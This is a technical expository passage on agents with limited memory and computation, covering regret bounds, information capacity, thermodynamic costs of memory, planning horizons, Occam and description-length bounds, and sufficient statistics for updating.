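Kumar and colleagues turn this pressure into a design problem. The aim is to maximise the average reward per step over an endless run,

$$\bar r=\liminf_{T\to\infty}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R_{t+1}\right],$$

while staying within a limit on computation at each step. The lim inf covers cases where the average never settles, by taking the lowest level to which it keeps returning. No finite stretch of time affects the result. An agent that wastes its first 10,000 steps can score as well as one that doesn't, which Kumar and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

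Kumar and colleagues argue that a limit on computation also limits memory in practice. A larger neural network takes more computation to run and train, and a larger external memory takes longer to search. In principle, an agent with limited computation could still store everything and read little of it.

Some designs loosen this link by dividing a network into parts called experts and using only a few at a time. M2.5 shares its basic design with the earlier M2, which has 229.9 billion parameters, according to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*. Only 9.8 billion of them, about 4 per cent, are active for any one token. Such a model is still large, but it needs little computation at each step for its size.

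The number of parameters is also a poor guide to information capacity. Large networks typically retain much less information from their data than their parameters could encode. Kumar and colleagues point out that a small network usually performs much better if it learns from a large network's outputs than if it learns from the original data. The small network could therefore represent the better solution, but training on the original data didn't find it.

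For an agent that only predicts, information capacity limits performance in a precise way. Suppose the agent's reward is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Kumar and colleagues prove that the best prediction from the agent state falls short of the best prediction from the full history by an average of

$$I(O_{t+1};H_t\mid X_t)\ \text{bits}.$$

An agent that predicts from its state instead of the full history loses at least the information about the next observation that the history contains and the state lacks. It loses more if it uses its state badly. One can also prove that a state holding $C$ bits improves the average score by at most $C$ bits per prediction, compared with predicting from no data.

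### Why regret never vanishes

In most theories of learning, an agent's regret per step falls towards zero as it learns. Kumar and colleagues use a stream of zeros and ones to show why a limited agent's regret may not. Each bit differs from the one before with a fixed probability $p$ that the agent doesn't know. The agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly.

Suppose $p$ is either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. An agent that knew $p$ would predict a change every time in the first case and never in the second, earning 0.9 per step on average in both. A full-history agent soon works out which case it is in, so its regret per step approaches zero.

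If an agent with one bit of state stores the latest bit, it has no room for information about $p$. If it always predicts a change, it scores 0.9 in one case and 0.1 in the other, for an average of 0.5. More experience doesn't help, because the agent can't store what it learns about $p$.

With these numbers, an agent with a one-bit state does better by storing its latest prediction than by storing the latest bit, although Kumar and colleagues describe storing the latest bit as the best use of that state. The agent predicts 1 if its last prediction and the new bit were both 0, and otherwise predicts 0. This earns about 0.86 if $p$ is 0.9 and 0.29 if $p$ is 0.1, an average of 0.58.

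With more memory, the agent can store the latest bit and use the rest of its state as a counter. The counter goes up after each change and down after each repetition, but never past its highest or lowest value. The agent predicts a change whenever the counter is in its upper half.

| Size of the state | What it holds | Average reward per step | Regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | Latest bit | 0.50 | 0.40 |
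| 1 bit | Latest prediction | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 2 bits | Latest bit and a one-bit counter | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 3 bits | Latest bit and a two-bit counter | 0.890 | 0.010 |
| 4 bits | Latest bit and a three-bit counter | 0.8999 | 0.0001 |

A run of unlikely bits can push the counter into the wrong half, however large the counter is, so the regret never reaches zero. But at four bits the regret is already negligible. Persistent regret is a serious problem only where the loss falls slowly as capacity grows.

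*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) defines a big world partly by how slowly prediction error falls as an agent's capacity grows. The paper calls an environment $k$-complex if the lowest prediction error an agent of capacity $c$ can reach shrinks in proportion to $1/c^k$. If $k=1$, cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times the capacity, however much the agent already has.

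Their example is Rule 110, a row of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule and can carry out any computation if the row is long enough. They trained neural networks to predict the cells while hiding part of the row. The error fell roughly as a power of the network's depth, their measure of capacity. They propose $k$-complexity as a requirement for test environments, partly because the errors of large language models have followed a similar curve. The proposal does not measure how complex the real world is.

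### Forgetting and relearning

An agent's average reward over an endless run depends only on how well it does from now on, so forgetting something that will never be useful again doesn't lower that average. Kumar and colleagues tested this with a neural network that learned to label images of handwritten digits. They scrambled the pixels and labels differently from one task to the next, so that little of what the network learned on one would help with another. One scrambling came back every other task, and the others each appeared only once.

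One experiment compared an agent that could store a million past examples with one that could store 1,000. The agent with the smaller memory forgot old tasks much faster, but the two had similar average accuracy. Forgetting can therefore be harmless, though the tasks in this experiment were designed to have little in common. Forgetting does more harm when later tasks build on earlier ones.

A limited agent may also need to keep learning even when the rules of its environment never change. Suppose an agent predicts electricity prices, which follow one pattern in summer and another in winter. A large agent can learn both patterns and then stop learning. A smaller agent with room for only one does better if it relearns the current season's pattern each time the season changes. The same two patterns repeat forever, though an observer might conclude that the environment keeps changing.

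Relearning helps here because today's pattern will probably still apply tomorrow. If the season changed at random every day, the agent would gain nothing by learning the latest pattern. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* describes a similar exception, in which every part of the history is equally informative about the future. Replacing old information with new may then be no better than ignoring the new information, in which case a limited agent can stop learning without losing anything. In other environments, it has to balance keeping old knowledge against learning new things, which is known as the stability-plasticity trade-off.

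### An agent inside its environment

According to the big world hypothesis, the world is so much larger than any agent that the agent does best to keep adapting an approximate solution. Kumar and colleagues model this by choosing a limit on the agent's capacity. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (December 2025) instead derives a limit by making the agent part of the environment it must predict.

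The environment can carry out any computation, and each of its parts changes according to the same rule, which depends only on nearby parts. Conway's Game of Life is one such environment, in which each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its eight neighbours. The agent is a finite region of the environment. Some of its cells receive observations, some hold the agent state and some produce actions. The paper proves that the region behaves exactly like an agent with memory in a partially observable environment if outside events can reach the agent state only through the observation cells.

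A finite region has a finite number of possible states, so an agent confined to one can't produce every pattern of behaviour. The region also has a minimum size, and one step of the agent may take many steps of the environment, so the agent generally can't observe its surroundings in full detail or react as quickly as they change.

To measure how well such an agent keeps adapting, the paper defines interactivity. Let $b_t$ be the agent's observation and action at time $t$, and let $K$ be Kolmogorov complexity. Over the next $T$ steps, interactivity is

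$$K(b_{t:t+T-1})-K(b_{t:t+T-1}\mid b_{0:t-1}).$$

An agent's interactivity is the complexity of its future behaviour minus the complexity that remains once its past behaviour is given. It is low for an agent that repeats one action, because its future is simple, and for an agent that acts at random, because its past does little to shorten the description of its future. High interactivity requires future behaviour that is complex but predictable from the past. The paper proves that the highest interactivity an agent can reach grows with its capacity.

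Calculating interactivity exactly would take more computing power than the agent has, so the experiments approximate it from prediction errors. One copy of a predictor stays fixed while another keeps learning, and the approximation is the amount by which learning reduces the error.

The experiments have no outside environment. The agent sees only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and trains a neural network to choose actions that the learning predictor can predict but the fixed one can't. It plans ten steps ahead. With a deep linear network, whose layers combine into a single linear function, the agent sustained its interactivity by producing a slowly changing wave. Adding layers raised interactivity a lot, while widening them raised it only slightly. With a standard nonlinear network, interactivity collapsed and the actions had no predictable structure.

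The comparison between the two networks is weaker than it looks because the training signal has to pass through every layer at each of the ten planned steps, or 40 layers in total for the deepest networks. The paper acknowledges that this can make training unstable and may explain part of the difference.

The paper also proves that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal, but this result follows largely from the paper's definition of the goal. If the predictor stops learning, the two errors are equal, so interactivity is zero by definition. An agent maximising some other reward might lose nothing by stopping, like the large agent in the two-season example once it has learned both patterns. The argument that the environment is always larger than the agent is more general because it doesn't depend on the goal, but it doesn't show how much the missing capacity matters for any particular task.

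### The energy cost of useless memory

Memory also takes energy. *The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) studies a system driven by a randomly changing signal and in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature. At each step, the change in the signal does work on the system, and the system then changes state in response.

Let $I_{\text{mem}}$ be the mutual information between the system's state and the present value of the signal, and $I_{\text{pred}}$ the mutual information between the same state and the signal's next value. When the signal changes, the average energy that the system wastes is

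$$\langle W_{\text{diss}}\rangle=k_BT\ln 2\,\big(I_{\text{mem}}-I_{\text{pred}}\big),$$

where $T$ here is the temperature, $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and the information is in bits. The difference in brackets is information that the system holds about the present but that doesn't help to predict what comes next. Still and colleagues call it "useless nostalgia". Over many steps, the total is a lower bound on the wasted energy, because the system can waste more as it responds to each change.

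At room temperature (about 300 kelvin), each useless bit wastes about $3\times10^{-21}$ joule. Suppose the signal is a fair coin toss at each step, and the system's state copies it. The copy holds one bit of information about the current toss but none about the next, so the system wastes that much energy at every step. If the signal instead repeats its last value nine times in ten, the copy holds about 0.53 bits about the next value, and the system wastes only about 47% as much energy.

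The energy lost to useless bits is large enough to matter for a molecule. Cells get about 0.5 electronvolts from one molecule of ATP, their main fuel, according to Still and colleagues. Only about 29 useless bits would use up that energy, and some molecular machines are close to 100 per cent efficient.

The thermodynamic bound has no practical effect on today's computer designs. M2.5's full cache of 50 gigabytes is about $4\times10^{11}$ bits. If all of it were useless, the minimum energy for each change in the signal would be about a billionth of a joule. A server that draws one kilowatt uses nearly a trillion times that much every second. Storing fewer numbers can still save energy, because the computer has fewer to move and calculate with.

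The theory also assumes that the system can't influence the signal, but an agent's actions usually affect what it observes. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (2025) extends the thermodynamic approach to agents that act. It defines a memory as maximally predictive if the past adds no information about the next observation beyond what the memory provides. This is the same condition as zero information loss in Kumar and colleagues' theorem.

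### Does a limit call for simplicity?

The thermodynamic bound increases only with memory that doesn't help with prediction, so a large state whose contents are all predictive wastes nothing by this measure, and neither does a system that remembers nothing. Still and colleagues therefore recommend getting as much predictive power as possible from a given amount of memory. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) adds that thermodynamics alone doesn't determine which distinctions are relevant to an agent.

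A larger memory can make a system more energy-efficient. *Thermodynamic Overfitting and Generalization* (2024) studied engines that extract energy from patterns in a sequence of inputs. Engines with more memory states extracted more energy from new sequences if they had trained on long enough sequences. After training on sequences of about 100 inputs, an engine with three states came close to perfect efficiency.

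The same reasoning applies to a limit on memory or computation. The one-bit agents in the table have equally large states, but one gets more reward because it uses its bit better. A second bit raises the reward much further. An agent with room for two bits has no reason to use only one unless the second has a drawback, such as requiring more computation at each step or more data to learn from. A resource limit sets the most an agent can use, and this reasoning supports choosing the contents of the state well within that limit.

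Choosing well also takes computation. Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent must compute its next state within the same budget as its actions. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) makes a similar point about agents that decide how much to compute. The computation used to make that decision must count towards the total unless it is negligible, and it should be much less than the computation used to choose an ordinary action.

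For example, suppose a language model replaces 100,000 tokens in its cache with a 2,000-token summary. Writing each summary token requires reading all 100,000 stored tokens, for a total of 200 million reads. Each later token then requires 98,000 fewer reads, so the summary reduces total work only if the task continues for more than about 2,000 tokens, roughly the length of the summary.

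## Proofs that simpler states and models need less data

An agent with memory and computation to spare may still do better by distinguishing fewer states, because it has to learn what to do in each one. If it splits one state into ten, each new state gets on average a tenth of the experience. Similarly, a model with enough adjustable parts can fit a small set of observations by chance and then predict new ones badly. Regret bounds make the point about states precise, and generalisation bounds do the same for models.

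### An optimistic learner

The learning agent that Dong and colleagues tried on the service station is a form of Q-learning with a proven regret bound. The designer supplies the situational state's update function. Besides the usual table of estimated values, the agent counts how often it has used each action in each situational state. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with a planning horizon of $\tau=1/(1-\gamma)$ steps no discounted total can exceed $\tau$. Every estimate starts at this maximum. At each step, the agent does the following:

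1. It takes the action with the highest estimate in its current state $s$, choosing at random if there is a tie.
2. It observes the result, works out the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and adds one to the visit count $N$ for the state and action it has just used.
3. It moves the estimate part of the way towards a new target:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt N}-Q(s,a)\Big].$$

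4. It cuts the estimate back to $\tau$ if the result is higher than that.

The step size $\alpha=(1+2\tau)/(N+2\tau)$ is 1 on the first visit and shrinks slowly afterwards. The term $\beta/\sqrt N$ is a bonus for actions that the agent has rarely tried. It keeps their estimates high, so the agent tries them, and if an action is bad, its estimate eventually falls. The agent therefore tries fast service even though slow service looks better at first.

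A fixed horizon would leave the agent permanently short-sighted, so the main version plans further ahead as it gains experience. At step 20, step 40, step 80 and so on, it resets its horizon to the fifth root of the step number. The fifth root balances two sources of regret. Ignoring constants and logarithms, learning values over a horizon of $\tau$ adds about $\tau^{3/2}\sqrt T$ regret over $T$ steps, and planning only $\tau$ steps ahead adds about $T/\tau$. The two are equal when $\tau=T^{1/5}$, which makes both $T^{4/5}$. The horizon grows very slowly, to about 15 steps after a million steps and 100 after more than ten billion.

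### What the regret depends on

Suppose the agent has $S$ situational states and $A$ actions. Dong and colleagues prove that its regret after $T$ steps, compared with the best full-history policy, is at most

$$\big(120\sqrt{SA\ln(2T^2)}+5\tilde\tau\big)T^{4/5}+4\bar\Delta T+(54SA+18\ln T)T^{1/5}+2\tilde\tau^5.$$

Here $\tilde\tau$ measures how long it takes to evaluate the best policy that uses only the situational state, and $\bar\Delta$ is the state's distortion. The number of hidden states in the environment doesn't appear in the bound, so the bound can hold even if that number is infinite. A more complex environment can still weaken the guarantee, but only by raising $\tilde\tau$ or $\bar\Delta$.

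The reward averaging time $\tilde\tau$ is the smallest number such that, from any starting history and over any number of steps $T$, the policy's expected average reward is within $\tilde\tau/T$ of its long-run average. A bad start can therefore lower the policy's total expected reward by at most $\tilde\tau$.

At the service station, the worst starting point is just after a customer has had slow service. Even if service is fast from then on, the station's reputation recovers only after 12 more customers. They arrive about once every ten steps, so recovery takes about 120 steps, during which the station earns about 6 dollars instead of 60, a shortfall of about 54 dollars. Profit per step ranges from −0.50 to 1 dollar, so rescaling rewards to between 0 and 1 divides the shortfall by 1.5, which gives an averaging time of about 36. If a policy could never recover from some early mistake, its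 averaging time might be infinite, and Dong and colleagues note that the bound would then be infinite too.

### Distortion and the long-run loss

When the bound is divided by $T$, every term shrinks towards zero except $4\bar\Delta$. The agent's average reward therefore ends up within four times the distortion of the best possible. For a horizon $\tau$, the distortion is

$$\Delta_\tau=\max_{s,a}\Big[\sup_{h:\,\phi(h)=s}Q_*(h,a)-\inf_{h:\,\phi(h)=s}Q_*(h,a)\Big],$$

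where $\phi(h)$ is the situational state after history $h$ and $Q_*(h,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. The bound uses $\bar\Delta$, the largest distortion over all horizons of at least $\tilde\tau$.

The factor of four combines two losses. The best policy based on the situational state can fall short of the best full-history policy by up to $\bar\Delta$, and the agent can fall short of that state-based policy by up to $3\bar\Delta$. Some standard planning methods do much worse with merged states. Dong and colleagues give an example where the loss is close to the distortion multiplied by the averaging time, even though the planner has an exact model of the environment.

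They also give a lower bound equal to the distortion. In their example, the agent earns 1 whenever it switches between two actions and 0 whenever it repeats one. Its situational state has only one value, so it can't record the last action. Alternating earns 1 per step, always taking the same action earns nothing, and the distortion is exactly 1.

The proof covers only the two policies that repeat a single action. Choosing each action by tossing a fair coin does better, as in the two rooms with coloured buttons. This earns 0.5 per step, so the example shows a loss of only half the distortion. The proof also assumes that the agent does no better than the best fixed policy based on its situational state. But a learning agent's estimates change as it acts, which could make it alternate between the two actions.

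The distortion term makes the bound far too loose for the service station, where using the one-bit state loses nothing. That state doesn't distinguish a vacant station with a perfect reputation from one whose last customer had slow service. Over long horizons, their values differ by about 54 dollars, so the bound allows a long-run loss of over 200 dollars per step, even though the station can't earn more than one dollar per step.

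### A longer window or a better summary

If the distortion is too high, a designer can let the agent remember more. Suppose each step has eight possible action-observation pairs, as at the service station, and the situational state is a window of recent steps. A window of one step has 8 possible states, and a window of five has $8^5=32{,}768$. The longer window can reduce distortion and never increases it, because it distinguishes all the histories that the shorter one does.

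But the leading term of the bound, $\sqrt{SA}\,T^{4/5}$, is now 64 times as large. Average regret is total regret divided by $T$, so $T^{1/5}$ must also be 64 times as large to offset this. The bound then guarantees a given average regret only after $64^5$, or about a billion, times as many steps. An agent that will run for a short time may be better off with the short window, despite its permanent errors, while one that runs long enough can make up for the slower learning that comes with the longer window.

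This is an upper bound on regret, so an agent with the longer window might need only a little more experience, because many of the 32,768 windows may be rare or impossible. The constants are also so large that, even with the one-bit state, the leading term alone exceeds the largest possible regret until about $4\times10^{16}$ steps. One reason is the size of the bonus. In a million-step run with a fixed horizon of ten, an action that never earns anything can keep the highest possible estimate until the agent has tried it about 450,000 times.

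Dong and colleagues warn that bounds of this kind tend to be very weak and give no precise guidance on design. The agent that did well in their simulations used a bonus about a ninth the size of the one in the theorem. It also kept its visit counts, whereas the theorem's agent resets them each time the horizon changes and in effect forgets what it has learned. The theorem's agent also improved in simulation, but only after a very long time.

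A better summary can reduce distortion with far fewer states than a longer window. At the service station, the agent could record whether the station is vacant, has a new customer, or has a customer whose service is already slow. It could also count the customers since the last slow service, stopping at 12. That gives $3\times13=39$ states and cuts the distortion from about 54 dollars to two or three cents. A window that shows the last 12 customers would cover at least 12 steps and could take $8^{12}$, or about 69 billion, values.

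Learning speed depends on more than the number of states. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (Chandak, Shah and colleagues, 2022) studies Q-learning on a state that may omit relevant history. The agent's value estimates still converge if it explores using a fixed random rule and the environment's statistics settle down. If the state predicts the next observation to within $\varepsilon$ of what the whole history predicts, each final estimate is within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ of the true optimal value. However, the omitted history adds an error during learning, and the paper gives only weak bounds on how fast this error fades. An agent with a small state that omits relevant history might therefore learn slowly as well as end up with inaccurate estimates.

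Both of these results take the state-update function as given. An agent that has to discover what to ignore also needs data for that. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (Efroni, Foster and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm for environments where the agent can't control part of what happens, such as the film on the robot's television. The amount of data it needs grows polynomially with the size of the part the agent can affect, and hardly at all with the size of the rest.

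### Planning less far ahead

An agent that learns a model from little data can also do worse by planning too far ahead. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) study agents that estimate a model and then plan as if it were exact. These agents may plan with a lower discount factor than the task's own.

With a discount factor of 0, the agent takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, so errors about what happens next can't mislead it. As the discount factor rises, the agent's choices depend more on its model, and more policies could look best. Suppose the rewards are known and each state has a single action with the highest immediate reward. Jiang and colleagues prove that the number of policies that could look best starts at one and never falls as the discount factor rises. Unless every state offers the same top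 reward, this number eventually reaches at least $A^{S-2}$ of the $A^S$ possible policies, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 out of 1,024.

Let $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ be the horizon the agent plans with and $H_{\text{task}}$ the horizon of the task. If the agent has seen $n$ outcomes of each action in each state and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its loss is at most

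$$(H_{\text{task}}-H)+2H^2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2SA|\Pi|/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. The first term is the cost of short-sightedness, and the second is the cost of trusting an inaccurate model. For 10 states, 2 actions and a task horizon of 100, with 95% confidence and all 1,024 policies as candidates, the bound is lowest at a horizon of about 10 when $n$ is 10,000. When $n$ is a million, it is lowest at about 96. At its lowest point for 10,000 samples, the bound still allows a loss of 95 out of a possible 100, so what it usefully shows is the direction of the effect.

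Simulations showed the same effect with far less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of this size and gave the planner between 2 and 20 outcomes of each action in each state. As the planner looked further ahead, its performance in the estimated model always improved, but its performance in the true environment improved and then got worse. The best horizon was longer when the planner had more data. Choosing the horizon by the bound would mean looking only one step ahead at all of these sample sizes, which is too cautious.

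Sometimes an agent can plan over a shorter horizon without doing any worse. Lefebvre and Durand (2025) point out in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* that the best policy in an environment with finitely many states and actions stops changing once the discount factor is high enough. Their own bound also accounts for how much the agent's actions affect what happens next. If the actions have no effect, the agent can safely consider only the next reward. Lefebvre and Durand argue that partial observability strengthens the case for short horizons, although calculating their bound requires knowing the true environment.

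Looking one step ahead fails at the service station, where an agent that considers only the next reward chooses slow service forever.

### Why a short model is unlikely to fit by luck

The argument for simple models starts from a similar problem, which is how to choose among many candidates. Suppose each of 1,024 models predicts a different sequence of results for ten coin tosses. One of them will get all ten right, but it is no better than the others at predicting the eleventh. A perfect record would be much stronger evidence of predictive ability if the model had been chosen before the tosses.

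The Occam bound makes this precise. Let $\hat R(h)$ be the fraction of $n$ training examples that model $h$ gets wrong, and $R(h)$ the probability that it gets a new example wrong. If the examples are independent draws from one source and someone chose the model before seeing them, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$P\big(R(h)>\hat R(h)+\varepsilon\big)\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

A learner chooses its model after seeing the examples, so the bound has to hold for every model at once. Let $L(h)$ be the length in bits of the model's description, in a language where no complete description is the beginning of another. A long string of random bits begins with the description of $h$ with probability $2^{-L(h)}$. Since the string can't begin with two different complete descriptions, these probabilities add up to at most 1.

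Now choose a total failure probability $\delta$ and allow each model a share of it, $\delta\,2^{-L(h)}$. Setting $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to that share and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a margin for each model. The probability that any model at all exceeds its margin is at most the sum of the shares, which is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model satisfies

$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

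*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states this bound for the shortest description of each model. No general method can find that description, but a longer one still gives a valid, looser bound. Researchers have used compressed networks to calculate such bounds for real language models.

The table shows the largest generalisation gap that the bound allows with 95% confidence.

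| Description length of the model | Largest gap with 10,000 examples | Examples needed for a gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 0.060 | 14,500 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.187 | 139,000 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.589 | 1,390,000 |

For a gap of 0.05, each extra bit of description requires about 139 more examples. The very large gap allowed in the last row is reasonable because 10,000 bits are enough to memorise the answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions.

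A short model gets a good guarantee from the bound only if it also fits the training data. Suppose the 100-bit model gets 30% of the training examples wrong, the 1,000-bit model 5% and the 10,000-bit model none. Their error rates on new data are then guaranteed to be at most 36%, 24% and 59%, so the 1,000-bit model has the best guarantee.

An agent's history usually breaks the assumption of independent examples. Each observation may depend on earlier ones and on the agent's own actions, so the bound doesn't apply directly to a model the agent learns as it acts.

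### Coding, probability and prediction

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, trades off a model's length against its fit. It selects the model that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and to encode the data with the model's help. If a model gives an outcome probability $p$, an efficient code can store that outcome in about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits.

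Suppose a coin lands heads 520 times in 1,000 tosses. Encoding the tosses takes 1,000 bits with a fair-coin model and about 998.8 bits with a model that gives heads a 52% chance. But specifying that bias precisely enough takes about 5 more bits, for a total of about 1,004, so the fair-coin model gives the shorter description. With 600 heads, a model that gives heads a 60% chance needs about 971 bits for the tosses and about 976 in total, which is 24 fewer than the fair-coin model needs.

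Bayesian statistics gives nearly the same answer without an explicit penalty for length. A model with an unknown bias spreads its probability over every bias the coin might have. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, the probability of a particular sequence with 520 heads is its average probability over all of them. Most biases fit the data badly, so that average is only about 1/25 of the probability under the best-fitting bias. This ratio is the Occam factor. The best-fitting bias makes the sequence 2.2 times as probable as a fair coin does, but after multiplying by 1/25, the sequence is about 11 times as probable under the fair coin as under the unknown-bias model. Encoding the sequence with the fair-coin model therefore takes about 3.5 fewer bits.

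Ray Solomonoff took this approach to its limit in the 1960s. His predictor averages the predictions of every computable model, initially giving each a weight of $2^{-L}$, and shifts weight towards the models that predict well. Suppose that one of them, with description length $L$, is the process that actually generates a sequence of zeros and ones. The mixture always gives the sequence at least $2^{-L}$ times the probability that the true process gives it. It can therefore need at most $L$ more bits than the true process to encode the whole sequence, however long that is. A standard inequality turns this into a limit on the errors in its predicted probabilities:

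$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{predicted}_t-\text{true}_t)^2\big]\le\frac{\ln2}{2}\,L.$$

For a 100-bit process, the total is at most about 35. On average, the predictor's probability is off by 0.1 or more on at most about 3,500 steps, even if it runs forever. This result doesn't require independent observations, so it suits an agent's history better than the Occam bound does.

Solomonoff's method shows that favouring simple models reduces the data needed for prediction, but no program can carry it out exactly, because it would have to consider every possible program. The method also never discards a model or forgets an observation, which makes it very different from a small agent.

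### Does the world have to be simple?

The Occam bound holds only for a language chosen before seeing the data. Otherwise, someone could give a table of memorised answers a one-bit name and claim a tiny gap. A language chosen in advance can still be a poor choice, because description lengths in two general-purpose languages can differ by a large constant. If that constant is 1,000 bits, a model that takes 100 bits in one language can take 1,100 in the other, which raises the gap allowed with 10,000 examples from 0.060 to 0.196. With ten million examples, the longer description allows a gap of only about 0.006.

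A deeper objection is that the proof doesn't require models to be simple in the everyday sense. It relies on the fact that only a few models can have short names, so it is unlikely that any of them would fit the data by luck. A language could give short names to a few very complicated models, and the bound would be tighter for them.

The bound also doesn't guarantee that some short model will fit the data. If the labels come from coin tosses, the bound still holds, and it implies that no short model can do much better than chance on the training examples. Goldblum and colleagues prove a version of this limit. By their formula, a 1,000-bit model of 10,000 random yes-or-no labels can almost never save more than about a tenth of a bit per label.

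The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a learner that does best on every problem. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that, averaged over all possible ways of assigning two labels to the data, every learner is right about unseen examples exactly half the time. Suppose there are three objects, and a learner has seen that the first two are red. Of the eight ways to colour three objects red or blue, two match what the learner saw, and the third object is red in one and blue in the other. If all eight are equally likely, a learner that guesses red because it prefers simple rules is no more likely to be right than one that guesses blue.

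The usual reply is that real problems are not a uniform sample of all possible ones. In a uniform sample, almost every data set is incompressible. The chance that a random string of bits has a description at least 20 bits shorter than itself is at most about one in 500,000. Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real labels are also incompressible by using trained neural networks to compress them. For two standard collections of labelled photographs, the compressed labels, the compressed network and the code needed to run it together took up far less space than a plain list of the labels. They got similar results on most of the data tables they tried, which lets them reject the uniform assumption with extremely high confidence.

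This reply has limits. People tend to collect and label data where they expect to find a pattern, so published data sets may be more regular than the world in general. Data also need only a little regularity to be more compressible than random noise, which doesn't show that the simplest model that fits is the right one. Finally, we rely on induction when we expect the next problem to resemble past ones, and David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that we can't justify induction without circular reasoning.

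Goldblum and colleagues recommend flexible models that prefer simple solutions, rather than small ones, because they can work with both small and large amounts of data. They also find that choosing among many learning methods by testing them on held-out data causes little overfitting. The Occam bound helps explain this, since specifying one of 1,000 trained models takes only about 10 bits, however large the models are. With 10,000 held-out examples and 95% confidence, the gap the bound allows between held-out error and true error rises only from 0.012 for a single model to 0.022 for the best of the thousand.

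## How simplicity affects updating

An agent that has learned a good model still has to keep it current. After most new observations, it only has to adjust the numbers in the model. Occasionally, an observation shows that the world has changed or that the model was wrong, and the agent has to replace part of what it has learned. With a small agent state, adjusting the model takes little computation, but replacing part of it can be harder because the state leaves out evidence that seemed irrelevant under the old model.

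### Updating by addition

The agent with the coin counters updates on each toss by adding one to a counter. Updating works in much the same way in other models. Suppose an agent measures a constant temperature with a sensor whose errors follow a normal distribution with a variance of 0.25. Precision is 1 divided by variance, so each reading has a precision of 4. If the agent's initial estimate has a precision of 1, six readings raise it to 25, and the variance falls from 1 to 0.04. To update the estimate itself, the agent needs only the number of readings and their sum.

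If the temperature drifts, old readings gradually lose their value. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity with normally distributed drift and noise, allows for this by discounting its old precision before adding the new. Suppose the temperature's deviation from its usual level shrinks by a factor $\eta$ at each step and then changes by a random amount with variance $\zeta^2$. If the agent's estimate has variance $V_t$ and the sensor's errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the update that Kumar and colleagues give is

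$$\frac{1}{V_{t+1}}=\frac{1}{\eta^2V_t+\zeta^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}.$$

The state is always two numbers, an estimate and its variance. If the model is right, no full-history agent can estimate the temperature better.

### When an exact summary can stay small

A sufficient statistic is a summary that supports the same conclusions about a model's unknown parameters as the full data. In the coin and constant-temperature examples, it consists of a few running totals. This works for any exponential family, meaning any set of distributions of the form

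$$f(x\mid\theta)=h(x)\exp\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k}c_i(\theta)\,T_i(x)-A(\theta)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the unknown parameters. To find the probability of many independent observations, the agent multiplies their separate probabilities, which adds up the exponents. Everything the data reveal about $\theta$ is then in the $k$ totals of $T_i(x)$ and the number of observations. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, the totals are the sum of the observations and the sum of their squares.

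The Pitman-Koopman-Darmois theorem shows that, under certain conditions, only exponential families have a sufficient statistic whose size stays fixed as data accumulate. The observations must be independent draws from one distribution, the range of possible values must not depend on the parameters, and some smoothness conditions must hold. For models that meet these conditions but aren't exponential families, the dimension of the statistic grows with the sample (*Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation*, 2015), so an agent that uses one must store more and more or lose information.

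For example, suppose the sensor's errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces huge errors. If the true temperature is $\theta$, the probability density of the readings $x_1,\ldots,x_n$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\prod_{t}\big(1+(x_t-\theta)^2\big)}.$$

The denominator is a polynomial in $\theta$ with roots $x_t\pm i$, where $i=\sqrt{-1}$. The roots give every reading but not the order, so an exact summary must contain all the readings. Keeping only their sum loses nearly all the information, because the average of any number of Cauchy readings is no more accurate than a single reading.

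The theorem holds only under certain conditions. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) points out that the uniform distribution is an exception when its range is unknown. If observations are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and an unknown limit, the largest one so far is a sufficient statistic, although this is not an exponential family. The size of a summary in the theorem is also measured in numbers rather than bits. Without a smoothness condition, an agent could therefore store all its observations in one very long number by interleaving their digits.

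An agent can also keep its storage fixed by considering fewer possibilities. If it allows only 100 possible temperatures, it can store a score for each and add to every score after each reading. Its updates are then exact even with Cauchy errors, and it never needs more than 100 scores, but it can't represent temperatures that fall between the ones on its list.

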